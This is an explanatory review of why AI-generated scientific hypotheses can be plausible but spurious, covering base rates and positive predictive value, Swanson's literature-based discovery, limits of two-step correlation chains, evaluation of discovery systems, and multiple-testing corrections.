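# Plausible but spurious connections in AI-generated scientific hypotheses, and how reviewers can catch them

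## What it means to accept a false connection

AI systems built on language models now propose large numbers of scientific connections, such as between a drug and a disease or a gene and a cell's response to radiation. Each comes with a fluent written explanation, and researchers must decide which to believe and which to test. In 2025, a system called Kosmos proposed that the activity of a cell line's DNA-damage genes before irradiation predicts how strongly its p53 pathway, which responds to DNA damage, is activated afterwards. The idea reads like textbook biology, but when Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) checked it against the data in *When AI Does Science*, they found only a weak negative correlation across four cell lines, and 75.6% of randomly chosen gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. Four cell lines are too few to disprove the idea, but these results give no reason to believe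 it.

A connection that an AI system proposes is a candidate link until someone tests it, and the system's explanation for it is its rationale. A spurious link is a candidate link that does not hold as stated, because the pattern behind it has some other origin. Most spurious links are still based on something real. The correlation may well be in the data, and the cited papers may well report what the rationale attributes to them, but what the link adds to them is wrong. Vetting means deciding, before a decisive test, whether a candidate link deserves belief or an experiment.

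### Where spurious links come from

The simplest source of false connections is chance, because anyone who compares enough variables will find some that move together by coincidence. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the example of a study that tests 100,000 gene variants for an association with schizophrenia, of which perhaps ten have a real one. If the study has a 60% chance of detecting each real association and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of the other variants, it will find about six real associations and about 5,000 false ones. Small samples also make chance correlations more likely. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 18 of those give a correlation at least as strong, in either direction, as the one behind the p53 proposal, so it is unsurprising that three quarters of random gene sets matched it.

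A shared cause can also link two things when neither affects the other. Suppose a genetic study pools two populations, and a certain gene variant and diabetes are both more common in one of them, but the diabetes comes from diet. In the pooled data, the variant will be correlated with diabetes even though it does nothing to cause it. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, list this mixing of genetic backgrounds among the reasons reported gene-disease associations fail to replicate.

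Other links rest on a generic signal that many variables share. In tumours, the activity of many genes rises and falls with how fast the cells divide, which is related to how patients fare. A score built from almost any dozen genes may therefore predict relapse. Kosmos proposed a twelve-gene score for prostate cancer that modestly predicted relapse, but about 37% of random twelve-gene scores had an effect at least as large. The score's predictive power may be real, but the suggestion that these particular genes have a special connection to relapse lacks support.

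Finally, a link can come from an inference that its premises do not support. Suppose a drug raises the level of an enzyme in liver cells, and the same enzyme protects neurons. A rationale might include the claim that the drug protects neurons. That claim can be false even if both premises are true and properly cited, for instance because the drug never reaches the brain. Checking the citations would therefore not reveal the error.

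Several of these sources can combine in a single link, and no single remedy works for all of them. More data of the same kind will usually expose a chance pattern. But it will make a link that comes from a shared cause or a generic signal look stronger, because the pattern really is in the data. It has no bearing on a faulty inference.

### Belief, a test, and novelty

A reviewer who accepts a link may mean that it is probably true, that it is worth testing, or that it is new and exciting. People easily confuse these judgements, but each one requires different information.

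Whether to believe a link depends on how probable it is, given everything already known. The decision to test it also depends on money and time. Roughly, a test is worth running when the probability that the link is true, multiplied by the value of establishing it, exceeds the cost of the test. A link with a one-in-twenty chance of being true is worth an afternoon at the bench if success would be worth more than twenty such afternoons. That chance is too low to justify a clinical trial, and certainly too low to justify believing the link. A connection's novelty means only that nobody has published it, and sometimes that is because the connection doesn't exist.

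A discovery announced in September 2026 shows that a finding can be well supported while its function is unknown and its novelty disputed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a family of enzymes that the company's AI agents found in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, alongside long arrays of repeated sequence. There is good reason to believe that the system exists, because the pattern is present in the DNA and the technical paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, reports that the arrays are highly active during infection. Nobody yet knows what the system does, so any proposed function still has to be tested. Its novelty is in dispute. Bot Mutiny's blog report *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) says that, according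 to a biologist in Copenhagen, his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. If so, the finding is less novel, but the evidence that the system exists is just as strong.

Scientists distinguish between whether a hypothesis is novel, feasible, likely to be true and worth adopting when they are asked about each separately. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses derived from their own recent preprints on these four questions, and 6,749 replied. The rated probability of truth counted for about two and a half times as much in the decision to adopt an idea as either feasibility or novelty. The more closely an AI hypothesis resembled the scientist's own, the more probable but less novel the scientist judged it, a pattern that a single overall score would have hidden.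 However, the ratings record what scientists thought of the ideas, not whether the ideas were true.

### How often an accepted link is true

Three quantities describe how well vetting works. The false acceptance rate is the share of spurious links that a reviewer accepts. The base rate is the share of all candidate links, accepted or not, that are true. The positive predictive value is the share of accepted links that are true. This is usually the number people care about, because they go on to use the accepted links.

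Write *b* for the base rate, *f* for the false acceptance rate and *t* for the share of true links that the reviewer accepts. Then:

positive predictive value = (*b* × *t*) / (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top of the fraction counts the true links that get through. The bottom counts everything that gets through.

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 links, of which 5% are true, and a reviewer accepts 80% of the true links and 30% of the spurious ones. The reviewer then accepts 40 of the 50 true links and 285 of the 950 spurious ones. Although the reviewer rejects most of the spurious links, only 40 of the 325 accepted links, or about 12%, are true, because the system proposed far more spurious links than true ones.

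The same reviewer, with the same skill, gets very different results from other batches of 1,000:

| Base rate | True links accepted | Spurious links accepted | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 297 | 3% |
| 5% | 40 | 285 | 12% |
| 20% | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| 50% | 400 | 150 | 73% |

With these error rates, most accepted links are true only if the base rate exceeds about 27%. A reviewer who has done well on a colleague's carefully chosen ideas may therefore do badly on a machine's long list while being just as careful.

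Base rates do vary this much in practice. The scenarios in Ioannidis's paper run from clinical trials of treatments with an even chance of working to gene searches in which false candidates outnumber true ones a thousand to one. Base rates also vary with the source of the ideas, and machine proposals don't always have the lower rate. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports on designs for proteins meant to stick to a chosen target. For one target, 40% of an Anthropic model's designs worked, against 3.7% for human entrants in an earlier competition. If the imaginary reviewer above had vetted both batches, about 64% of the accepted AI designs would have worked and about 9% of the accepted human ones.

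Reviewers also can't estimate the base rate from the published literature, because failed hypotheses so often go unpublished. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines the "null result gap" as the difference between the apparent success rate of hypotheses in print and the rate at which they survive testing, and puts it at roughly 0.35 for cancer biology. The paper warns that AI systems absorb this optimism from what they read. Human reviewers may absorb it too, since they read the same journals.

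Reviewers can seldom change the base rate, but they can try to accept more of the true links or fewer of the spurious ones. At a base rate of 5%, accepting every true link instead of 80% of them would raise the positive predictive value only from 12% to 15%. Cutting the false acceptance rate from 30% to 10% instead would raise it from 12% to 30%. When true links are rare, learning to reject spurious links therefore improves a reviewer's judgments far more than learning to recognize a few more true ones.

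The reason is clearer when the formula is written in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted link is true equal the odds before review multiplied by *t*/*f*, the ratio of the two acceptance rates. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 19 and the ratio is 80/30, or about 2.7. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) apply this reasoning to AI output that people accept because it looks convincing. If false results look convincing as often as true ones, the ratio falls to 1 and the positive predictive value drops to the base rate. In the example, a reviewer who also accepted 80% of the spurious links would pass 800 links, of which 40, or 5%, would be true, the same share as if the links were chosen at random.

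This reasoning is Bayes' theorem, and Ioannidis used it in the same way, with a statistical test in place of the reviewer. His version starts from *R*, the ratio of true to false relationships, which makes the base rate *R*/(*R* + 1). The positive predictive value is then (1 − β)*R* / (*R* − β*R* + α), where 1 − β is the chance that the test detects a true relationship and α is the chance of a false alarm. Ioannidis concluded that most published findings are false. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suppose, but objected that under the model no study can supply more than modest evidence, which makes the argument partly circular. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that other critics found the model's assumptions too pessimistic.

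The dispute is more about the formula's inputs than the formula itself, and the inputs need the same caution when the formula is applied to vetting. The 5%, 80% and 30% above are illustrations, not measurements. The model also treats every acceptance alike, although a reviewer may be almost sure of one link and barely persuaded of another.

Low values also occur in real research. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of reported associations between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 associations studied three or more times, only six (under 4%) replicated consistently. Some of the other 160 may still be true, since small studies often miss real effects, but a reader who had believed all 166 would have been wrong about many of them.

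Whether 12% is a bad result depends on what the reviewer meant by accepting a link. The 325 accepted links are nearly useless as a list of things to believe, but they are a better list of things to test than the full set of candidates. A laboratory that tested all 1,000 candidates would run 20 experiments for every true link it found, while one that tested only the accepted links would run about eight but miss the ten true links that the reviewer rejected.

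### Why testing now sets the pace

An AI research system is built on language models and proposes hypotheses, and it may also search the literature, analyse data or run experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes systems ranging from assistants that work under close human direction, to agents that carry out whole computational studies, to systems that design experiments and revise their hypotheses based on the results. These systems can work at a very large scale. In the search that led to the disputed enzymes, AI agents surveyed genes drawn from 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

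In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics, withheld what the laboratory did next, and asked the agents to commit to a next step. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and the best two met about 41% of the grading criteria. Those criteria follow what the laboratory decided, which may not always have been the best choice.

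Testing has not sped up to match. A computer can check a mathematical proof almost at once, but Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative. Generating ideas faster also saves little time if that step was only a small part of the project. Blekhman calculates in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that if reading and hypothesis-making take up 5% of a project, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the whole by less than 5%.

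Some scientists already report that untested hypotheses are piling up. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The scientists came from online panels, so the sample may over-represent heavy users of AI. The survey also doesn't show how many hypotheses in the backlog are spurious. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, says in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that it did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

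## How machines propose connections between findings

The probability that a proposed link is true depends partly on how a machine produced it. Decades before language models, researchers used computers to propose links by combining published findings that no one had yet brought together, a practice called literature-based discovery. Language models now do much the same thing in more fluent prose, and researchers in the older field have had forty years to learn where it goes wrong.

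### Swanson's ABC model

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, began the field in 1986 with a hypothesis about fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers constrict in the cold. Papers on fish oil reported that it makes blood less viscous and makes platelets, the cell fragments that start clots, less likely to clump. Papers on Raynaud's reported that similar changes in the blood might relieve it. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, an idea he could not find in any published paper. He drew on 25 articles about fish oil and 34 about Raynaud's, and nothing in their reference lists suggested that the two groups were related. He called such a connection "undiscovered public knowledge". As Bekhuis explains in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (2006), both halves are published, but the researchers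 who know one half are unaware of those who know the other.

Researchers call this pattern the ABC model. Here A is fish oil, B is blood viscosity and C is Raynaud's syndrome. If one set of papers connects A with B, another connects B with C, and no paper connects A with C, then A–C is a candidate link. B is the bridging term, which connects the two sets of papers.

A computer can do the first part of this work by listing the terms that two literatures share. Cestnik, Kastrin and colleagues (2025), in *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines*, repeated the search on the titles of 1,273 papers about Raynaud's and 153 about fish oil, all from before December 1985. The Raynaud's titles contained 4,554 distinct words and two-word phrases, the fish oil titles 1,059, and 27 appeared in both. Only three of the 27 were bridging terms Swanson had identified: blood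 viscosity, platelet aggregation and vascular reactivity. Someone who knows the medicine still has to pick those three out from the other 24.

Swanson's next well-known hypothesis, in 1988, was that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine. He found eleven indirect connections between the two. One runs through spreading cortical depression, a slow wave of disturbed activity across the surface of the brain. Researchers had implicated it in migraine, and other work had shown that magnesium inhibits it.

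Clinical trials later gave both hypotheses some support. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial that randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the median time before an attack in a cold-exposure test rose from about 31 to about 47 minutes in the fish oil group. Swanson presented an early report of this trial as support for his method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge* (1989). *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996) reports a trial of 81 patients in which attack frequency fell by 41.6% on magnesium and 15.8% on placebo.

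But the migraine link was not entirely new. In *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011), Swanson recalls that his 1988 article had discussed a few earlier papers connecting magnesium with migraine directly. Three of those papers had received only two citations between them before 1988, but received about 57 over the next ten years, nearly all from articles that also cited Swanson. His contribution there may have been to draw attention to a neglected idea.

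These two cases show that the method can produce links worth testing. We can't estimate from them how often it does, because they became well known for succeeding.

### Open and closed discovery

Swanson's model can run in two ways, which Crichton, Baker and colleagues (2020) define in *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery*. In closed discovery, the user supplies both A and C, and the system looks for bridging terms that could connect them. This helps to assess an existing hypothesis. In open discovery, the user supplies only one end, such as a disease, and the system follows every bridging term to whatever it reaches. The choice affects the base rate, because a person who enters a pair into a closed search usually has some reason to suspect a connection, while an open search returns whatever its rules allow.

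Cestnik and colleagues also reproduced the magnesium hypothesis as an open search. They began with 1,156 papers on migraine and the subject headings that indexers at the US National Library of Medicine had assigned to them. They kept only headings for proteins, disease processes and similar categories, which reduced the number from 1,812 to 116. From these they chose three bridging terms: vasoconstriction, platelet aggregation and spreading cortical depression. New searches on the three terms led to 11, 73 and 13 further headings, and ten headings appeared in all three results. Calcium and magnesium ranked highest. The literature already connected calcium directly to migraine, so magnesium was the most promising new candidate.

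Choices made during the search kept that list to ten candidates. If the search had accepted every heading that at least one bridging term reached, there would have been at least 73. It also used only three of 116 possible bridging terms. If a disease has 100 bridging terms and each leads to 100 further concepts, an open search can return up to 10,000 candidates. Allowing a second bridging term in the chain raises the limit to a million.

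In *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*, Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015) recorded which biomedical terms were directly related in a table with one row and one column per term. Multiplying such a table by itself counts the two-step paths between every pair of terms, and any pair with a path but no direct relation is a candidate link. When the researchers treated two terms as related if they appeared in the same abstract, they found 14.6 billion candidate links among about 233,000 terms in six years of papers. That is more than half of all possible pairs, so a reviewer can infer almost nothing from a pair's presence on the list.

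A system can also propose a correct connection through meaningless intermediate terms. Preiss and colleagues' system initially connected fish oil with Raynaud's through "patient" and "volunteer helper". Blood viscosity appeared as a linking term only after they merged synonyms and removed unhelpful categories. A reviewer who looked only at the two ends of the initial link would have credited the system with a discovery it had reached by accident.

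Good candidates can also rank low. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004), Wren ran open searches from both of Swanson's diseases and ranked the results by how many bridging terms they shared with the disease. Fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium came 166th for migraine. Reading further down the list takes a lot of work. In *Literature-Related Discovery* (2007), Kostoff, Block and colleagues describe inspecting about 270,000 phrases by eye to find about 130 potential treatments for Raynaud's.

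### Why two true steps need not make a true chain

The ABC model assumes that if A is related to B and B to C, then A is probably related to C. Even with perfect measurements, this does not follow. Suppose that A and B have a correlation of *r*₁, and B and C a correlation of *r*₂. The correlation between A and C must then lie between these limits:

*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

If both correlations are 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the square root is 0.75, so the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1.0. A and C can therefore be uncorrelated or even negatively correlated, although both known correlations are positive.

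To see why, we can measure all three quantities in standard units and divide A into a part that B predicts and a remainder that is unrelated to B. We can divide C in the same way. The predicted parts contribute *r*₁*r*₂ to the correlation between A and C. The remainders contribute the rest, and they can be related to each other in any way. Neither step of the chain contains information about how the remainders are related, so more evidence for the two steps cannot determine the correlation between A and C.

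Suppose two types of immune cell, A and C, compete, so that patients with more of one tend to have less of the other, with a correlation of −0.5. If the two types vary equally, each has a correlation of 0.5 with B, their total count. A correlation of −0.5 is the lowest that A and C can have when each has a correlation of 0.5 with B. One paper could correctly report that A rises with B, and another that C does. A system that joined the two findings would wrongly propose that A and C rise together.

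The range narrows as the steps become stronger:

| Correlation at each step | Correlation of A and C if B is their only connection | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.82 to 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.02 to 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.28 to 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.62 to 1.00 |

A and C are guaranteed to have a positive correlation only if *r*₁² + *r*₂² is greater than 1. If the two steps are equal, each must exceed about 0.71. The middle column also shows that correlation weakens along the chain. Even if viscosity were the only connection between an oil and a disease, two steps of 0.5 would give a correlation of just 0.25.

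Many literature-based systems record only that two terms appear together, which is less informative than a correlation and doesn't show whether A raises or lowers B. This omission is easy to overlook. Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025), in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery*, summarize Swanson's argument with both steps reversed, linking fish oil to high viscosity and Raynaud's to low. The conclusion still seems to follow because the two reversals cancel out. If only one step had been reversed, the same reasoning would have predicted that fish oil makes Raynaud's worse.

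Counting shared terms can also make evidence of a drug's harm look like evidence of benefit. In *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?*, the text-mining researcher Ronald Kostoff (2008) discusses a system that proposed the antipsychotic drug chlorpromazine for an enlarged heart because the two shared many bridging terms. The drug has a record of adverse effects on the heart, which alone would produce many shared terms. The system's developers found that the drug reduced enlargement in mice, but two specialists told Kostoff that the evidence didn't justify pursuing it in people.

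A chain can also fail because its two steps hold under different conditions. Another system found that Huntington's disease and diabetes both involve reduced insulin, and its developers suggested insulin as a treatment for Huntington's. A Huntington's expert told Kostoff that the disease involves a problem with releasing insulin, not the deficiency seen in type 1 diabetes, so there was no reason to expect injections to treat it. The system had linked the diseases through a term that covered two different faults. The steps may also differ in dose. A compound may block an enzyme in a dish at a hundred times the concentration that a patient's blood could safely reach, so the finding is true but has no bearing on treatment.

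Even Swanson's best-known success went further than the trial's evidence. He linked fish oil to Raynaud's in general, but the trial found a benefit only in primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, and not in secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma. At most 12 of the 32 patients had the secondary form, too few to rule out a benefit for them.

### How researchers score these systems

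Developers usually test a literature-based system by giving it only the papers published before a known discovery and checking how high it ranks the right answer. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, argues that this practice has left the field "built on sand". Most tests reuse the same few cases, above all Swanson's two, and so few cases can't show that a method works in general. Developers who already know the answer can also be influenced by it, perhaps without noticing.

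Researchers who replicate a discovery already know the answer, which can influence their choices. In a well-known 1996 replication, Gordon and Lindsay reproduced the fish oil discovery by listing frequent terms in papers about Raynaud's and then following up blood viscosity. Kostoff and colleagues point out that blood viscosity ranked high on the list but not first, and they see no evidence that anyone would have chosen it without knowing that it led to fish oil.

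Systems that propose too many connections can also score well on replication tests. Preiss and colleagues tried to replicate seven past discoveries. A tool that extracts statements such as "X treats Y" from sentences recovered all seven, and two other language-analysis tools recovered five each. The crude method of pairing terms from the same abstract was guaranteed to recover all seven as well, because its billions of candidates include everything the other tools find.

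Time slicing is the main alternative. Researchers choose a cut-off date, run the system on earlier papers and count how many of its candidates appear in later ones. This supplies many more test cases, and it penalizes a system for flooding its users. Preiss and colleagues used papers from 2000 to 2005 to generate candidates and papers from 2006 to 2010 to check them. The table shows some of their results, with the ratio in the last column calculated from their counts:

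| Rule for treating two terms as related | Candidate links | Found in later papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same abstract | 14.6 billion | 762,474 | 1 in 19,150 |
| Same sentence | 5.7 billion | 1,104,869 | 1 in 5,157 |
| Same title | 787 million | 1,392,441 | 1 in 565 |
| Statements such as "X treats Y" | 198 million | 1,268,934 | 1 in 156 |
| Grammatical relations | 74 million | 885,203 | 1 in 84 |

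Stricter rules clearly produce much better lists, although the comparison somewhat favours the last two because the same language-analysis tools also supplied the list of correct answers. These ratios are not base rates, because a link can be true even if nobody published it within five years, and two terms can appear together in a later paper without any real connection.

Moreau considers time slicing an improvement but still unfit for purpose, because most later pairings are not discoveries. A system gets credit for predicting pairs such as Ebola and professional burnout, or Alzheimer's disease and "elderly", because they appear together in the medical literature. The test also depends heavily on how a discovery is defined. Preiss and colleagues counted 1,964,016 new relations when detection by any one of their three tools was enough, but only 4,106 when all three had to detect them. Crichton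 and colleagues note that a candidate missing from the later papers may be false or may simply not have been studied yet. Time slicing therefore can't measure the false acceptance rate, which requires links known to be false.

Expert review of individual cases has not been reliable either. In 2006, Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt published three claimed discoveries from the LitLinker system, concerning Alzheimer's disease, migraine and schizophrenia. In a 2007 letter to the same journal, Kostoff showed that none was new. By his account, he searched using only the wording of LitLinker's developers and found several earlier papers on the Alzheimer's and migraine links and an earlier patent on the schizophrenia link. The developers published a reply in the same issue. Moreau notes that the reviewers had presumably checked the three cases, but nobody questioned them before Kostoff's letter appeared.

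The letter showed that the links were old, not that they were false, but it suggests that reviewers had not done a fairly simple search. LitLinker described each paper by its subject headings. Kostoff explains that indexers sometimes leave out a relevant heading, so a connection stated plainly in a paper's text can look like a gap in the literature. His group's remedy was to search the full text of papers on the disease, the papers that cite the proposed treatment, and the patents, and then to ask experts on both the disease and the treatment.

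By that standard, even the fish oil discovery is doubtful. Kostoff and colleagues cite a 1984 paper by Woodcock and others, "Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease". Doctors commonly class Raynaud's as a peripheral vascular disease, so whether Swanson found something new depends on how broadly one defines the Raynaud's literature. Kostoff's group had a competing method to promote, and its own list of potential discoveries for Raynaud's includes fish oil.

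Kostoff also argues that a gap between two heavily studied fields is a warning sign. If nobody has published an obvious link between them, researchers may have tried it and found nothing. Over 2,300 papers dealt with curcumin, an ingredient of turmeric, and more than a fifth of them addressed its effect on inflammation. When a system proposed curcumin for Crohn's disease and multiple sclerosis, which both involve inflammation, Kostoff found that others had already made the connection.

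### How language models propose links

Later systems gave the ABC model better information. Many store findings in a knowledge graph, a network in which each connection can carry a label such as "treats", and predict which connections are missing. Kastrin and colleagues describe how the field has since used language models to move from predicting pairs of terms to writing whole hypotheses in sentences. A language model can specify the direction of an effect, the tissue and the patients concerned, whether or not the evidence supports these details.

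AI research systems usually combine several steps. In retrieval, the system searches databases and adds relevant papers to the model's input, so that the model need not rely on what it learned in training. In generation, the model writes candidate links, each with a rationale. In self-critique, the same model or another copy of it looks for flaws, and the system revises or discards the weaker proposals. Finally, the system ranks the proposals to select which ones a person will see.

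Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system that assigns these steps to separate agents, all based on the company's Gemini model. A generation agent proposes hypotheses, and a proximity agent groups similar ones to keep the collection varied. A reflection agent reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty. A ranking agent then runs a tournament of simulated debates between pairs of hypotheses. An evolution agent refines and combines the winners and returns them to the tournament, and a meta-review agent writes up the result. According to Google DeepMind, most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses against literature and data. Laboratories have tested some proposals from this system and from a comparable one called Robin.

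The tournament uses Elo ratings, a method from chess. In the standard version, a hypothesis with a lead of *D* points should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of its comparisons, so a lead of 400 points means about ten wins in eleven. After each comparison, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move if the win was unexpected.

These ratings are relative, so if every hypothesis in a tournament is false, one will still finish first, perhaps with a large lead. A rating predicts how often the judging model will choose a hypothesis over others, not whether an experiment will support it. The tournament therefore raises the share of true links among the finalists only to the extent that the model chooses true hypotheses over false ones. Running more rounds measures the model's choices more precisely but doesn't make them more accurate.

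Freeman, Millikin and colleagues (2025), in *SKiM-GPT*, use a language model for the narrower task of vetting the output of an ABC search. The user supplies lists of terms, such as a disease, human genes and approved drugs. The first stage finds pairs of terms that appear together in abstracts more often than expected by chance. A small language model then discards irrelevant abstracts. A larger one reads the rest and scores the hypothesis from −2 (strongly refuted) to +2 (strongly supported), with an explanation.

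On 14 hypotheses linking a disease, a gene and a drug, the system's scores agreed closely with those of four biologists (weighted kappa 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). All four biologists co-wrote the paper, and two of them had chosen the hypotheses. They also scored the same abstracts as the system, so the result shows that the model reads abstracts much as they do, but not that either can predict the outcome of an experiment.

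In another test, Freeman and colleagues examined the top 20 results of a search for breast cancer drugs. The system correctly supported 16 links and rejected three. It could not score the last one because the abstracts for that link used "SLN" to mean "sentinel lymph node", not the gene. The researchers marked the system's answers against existing clinical or mechanistic evidence, so the test measured whether it recognizes known links. These ranged from established treatments, such as olaparib for cancers with BRCA mutations, to drugs that help only some patients. The test also contained only four spurious links. A reviewer who accepted half of all spurious links would have about a 6% chance of accepting none of the four.

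The system's scores also depend heavily on the abstracts it receives. Without any abstracts, it rated approved breast cancer drugs as effective. When Freeman and colleagues gave it invented abstracts reporting that the drugs do not work, its scores supported that conclusion. They intended this dependence because they wanted users to be able to trace a score to its sources. But it also means that flaws in the sources affect the scores, including gaps left by failed experiments that nobody published. Still, the system saves a lot of time and money. The biologists needed an average of 8.4 hours to read 159 abstracts, while the system took about 14 minutes and cost $8.62.

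### How often models bridge existing work

Language models can in principle propose any kind of idea, but without guidance they often propose bridges. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (July 2026), Chen, Zhao and Cohan compared ideas from nine models with those in 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, gave the models the titles and abstracts of these works, and asked each model for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified every human and machine idea by its motivation and method. Its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 150 papers.

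Only 12.1% of the human ideas aimed to connect separate literatures, methods or lines of evidence, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the ideas from each of the nine models. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of model ideas. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the ideas from two of the models and 2.35% of the human ones. Humans proposed replacing a specific component in 9.13% of their ideas, compared with 0.92% for the models.

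Reasoning made the imbalance worse in the two models tested with and without it. The share of bridging ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1% in Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers didn't bring the models closer to the human pattern either. Given the same papers, these two models also produced ideas that resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea. If two models propose the same bridge, a reviewer should therefore not treat their agreement as independent evidence for it. Bao and colleagues' survey of scientists also found that models rarely propose that two things are unrelated.

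Bridging ideas can be good, and many of those in the study combined methods instead of claiming that one thing affects another. Bridging ideas that do make such a claim have the same weakness as any ABC chain. A reviewer who moves from human to machine proposals should expect to see this kind of claim much more often.

The size of the difference may vary by setting. The study compared human ideas that had made it to publication with the models' unfiltered first attempts. The instructions also asked the models to look for gaps across several papers, which may have encouraged bridging, although Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other wordings. They did not test systems that search the literature themselves or revise their ideas over many rounds, as Co-Scientist does.

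## Why false connections can look real

A spurious link can have a tiny p-value, a correlation that holds in a second dataset and a rationale that makes biological sense. A large enough search produces small p-values by chance, and a generic signal produces correlations that replicate. A person or a language model can then write a biological explanation for either.

### What a large search finds by chance

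The p-value of a result is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Suppose an AI system tests 40,000 independent candidate links, none of which is real. Each test has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, so about 2,000 will look significant. The smallest p-value will typically be about 0.00002, which would look like very strong evidence to anyone who didn't know about the other tests.

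One of the two usual ways to correct for this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05 / 40,000, or 0.00000125. The chance of even one false positive in the whole search is then at most 5%.

The false discovery rate correction, which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in 1995, allows some false positives but limits their share of the accepted results. For 40,000 tests, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th smallest with *k* × 0.05 / 40,000. The researcher then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and accepts that result and all those before it. On average, at most 5% of the accepted results are false.

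To compare the two, suppose that 200 of the 40,000 links are real, and that each of these has an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05:

| Rule | Threshold | True links accepted | Spurious links accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 160 | 1,990 |
| False discovery rate, 5% | about 0.00002 | about 14 | fewer than 1 |
| Bonferroni | 0.00000125 | about 4 | almost none |

Without a correction, only 7% of the accepted links are true. Both corrections remove nearly all the spurious links but also most of the true ones, because real effects of this size are hard to distinguish from the strongest of 39,800 coincidences. The false discovery rate correction keeps more of the true links, so it suits a search for links to test. Bonferroni makes more sense when a single false claim would do serious harm.

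Neither correction works unless the researcher knows how many links the search covered. Suppose a system reports one link with a p-value of 0.00002 and mentions ten comparisons. The Bonferroni threshold for ten tests is 0.005, so the link passes easily. But if the system actually searched 40,000 links, at least one p-value that small would turn up 55% of the time even if none of the links were real.

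It can be hard to establish how many attempts came before a reported result. An AI research system may try several patient subgroups, outcomes and ways of cleaning the data, and discard dozens of ideas during self-critique, before it writes up one result. Each attempt is another opportunity for a false connection to appear by chance. A reviewer can't work out the number of attempts from the reported p-value, however small it is.

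### Patterns that large datasets must contain

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, argue that more data makes the problem of false connections worse. They were responding to a popular claim that, with enough data, correlations could replace scientific theories.

Their argument uses Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which patterns any sufficiently large structure must contain. The string 01100110 does not contain three evenly spaced copies of the same digit. Adding a 0 to the end creates evenly spaced zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 creates evenly spaced ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. Every string of nine 0s and 1s contains such a pattern, even one produced by tossing a coin. Other theorems guarantee longer patterns, and patterns among groups of variables, once a database is large enough. Since random data must contain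 these patterns too, finding one is not evidence of an underlying law.

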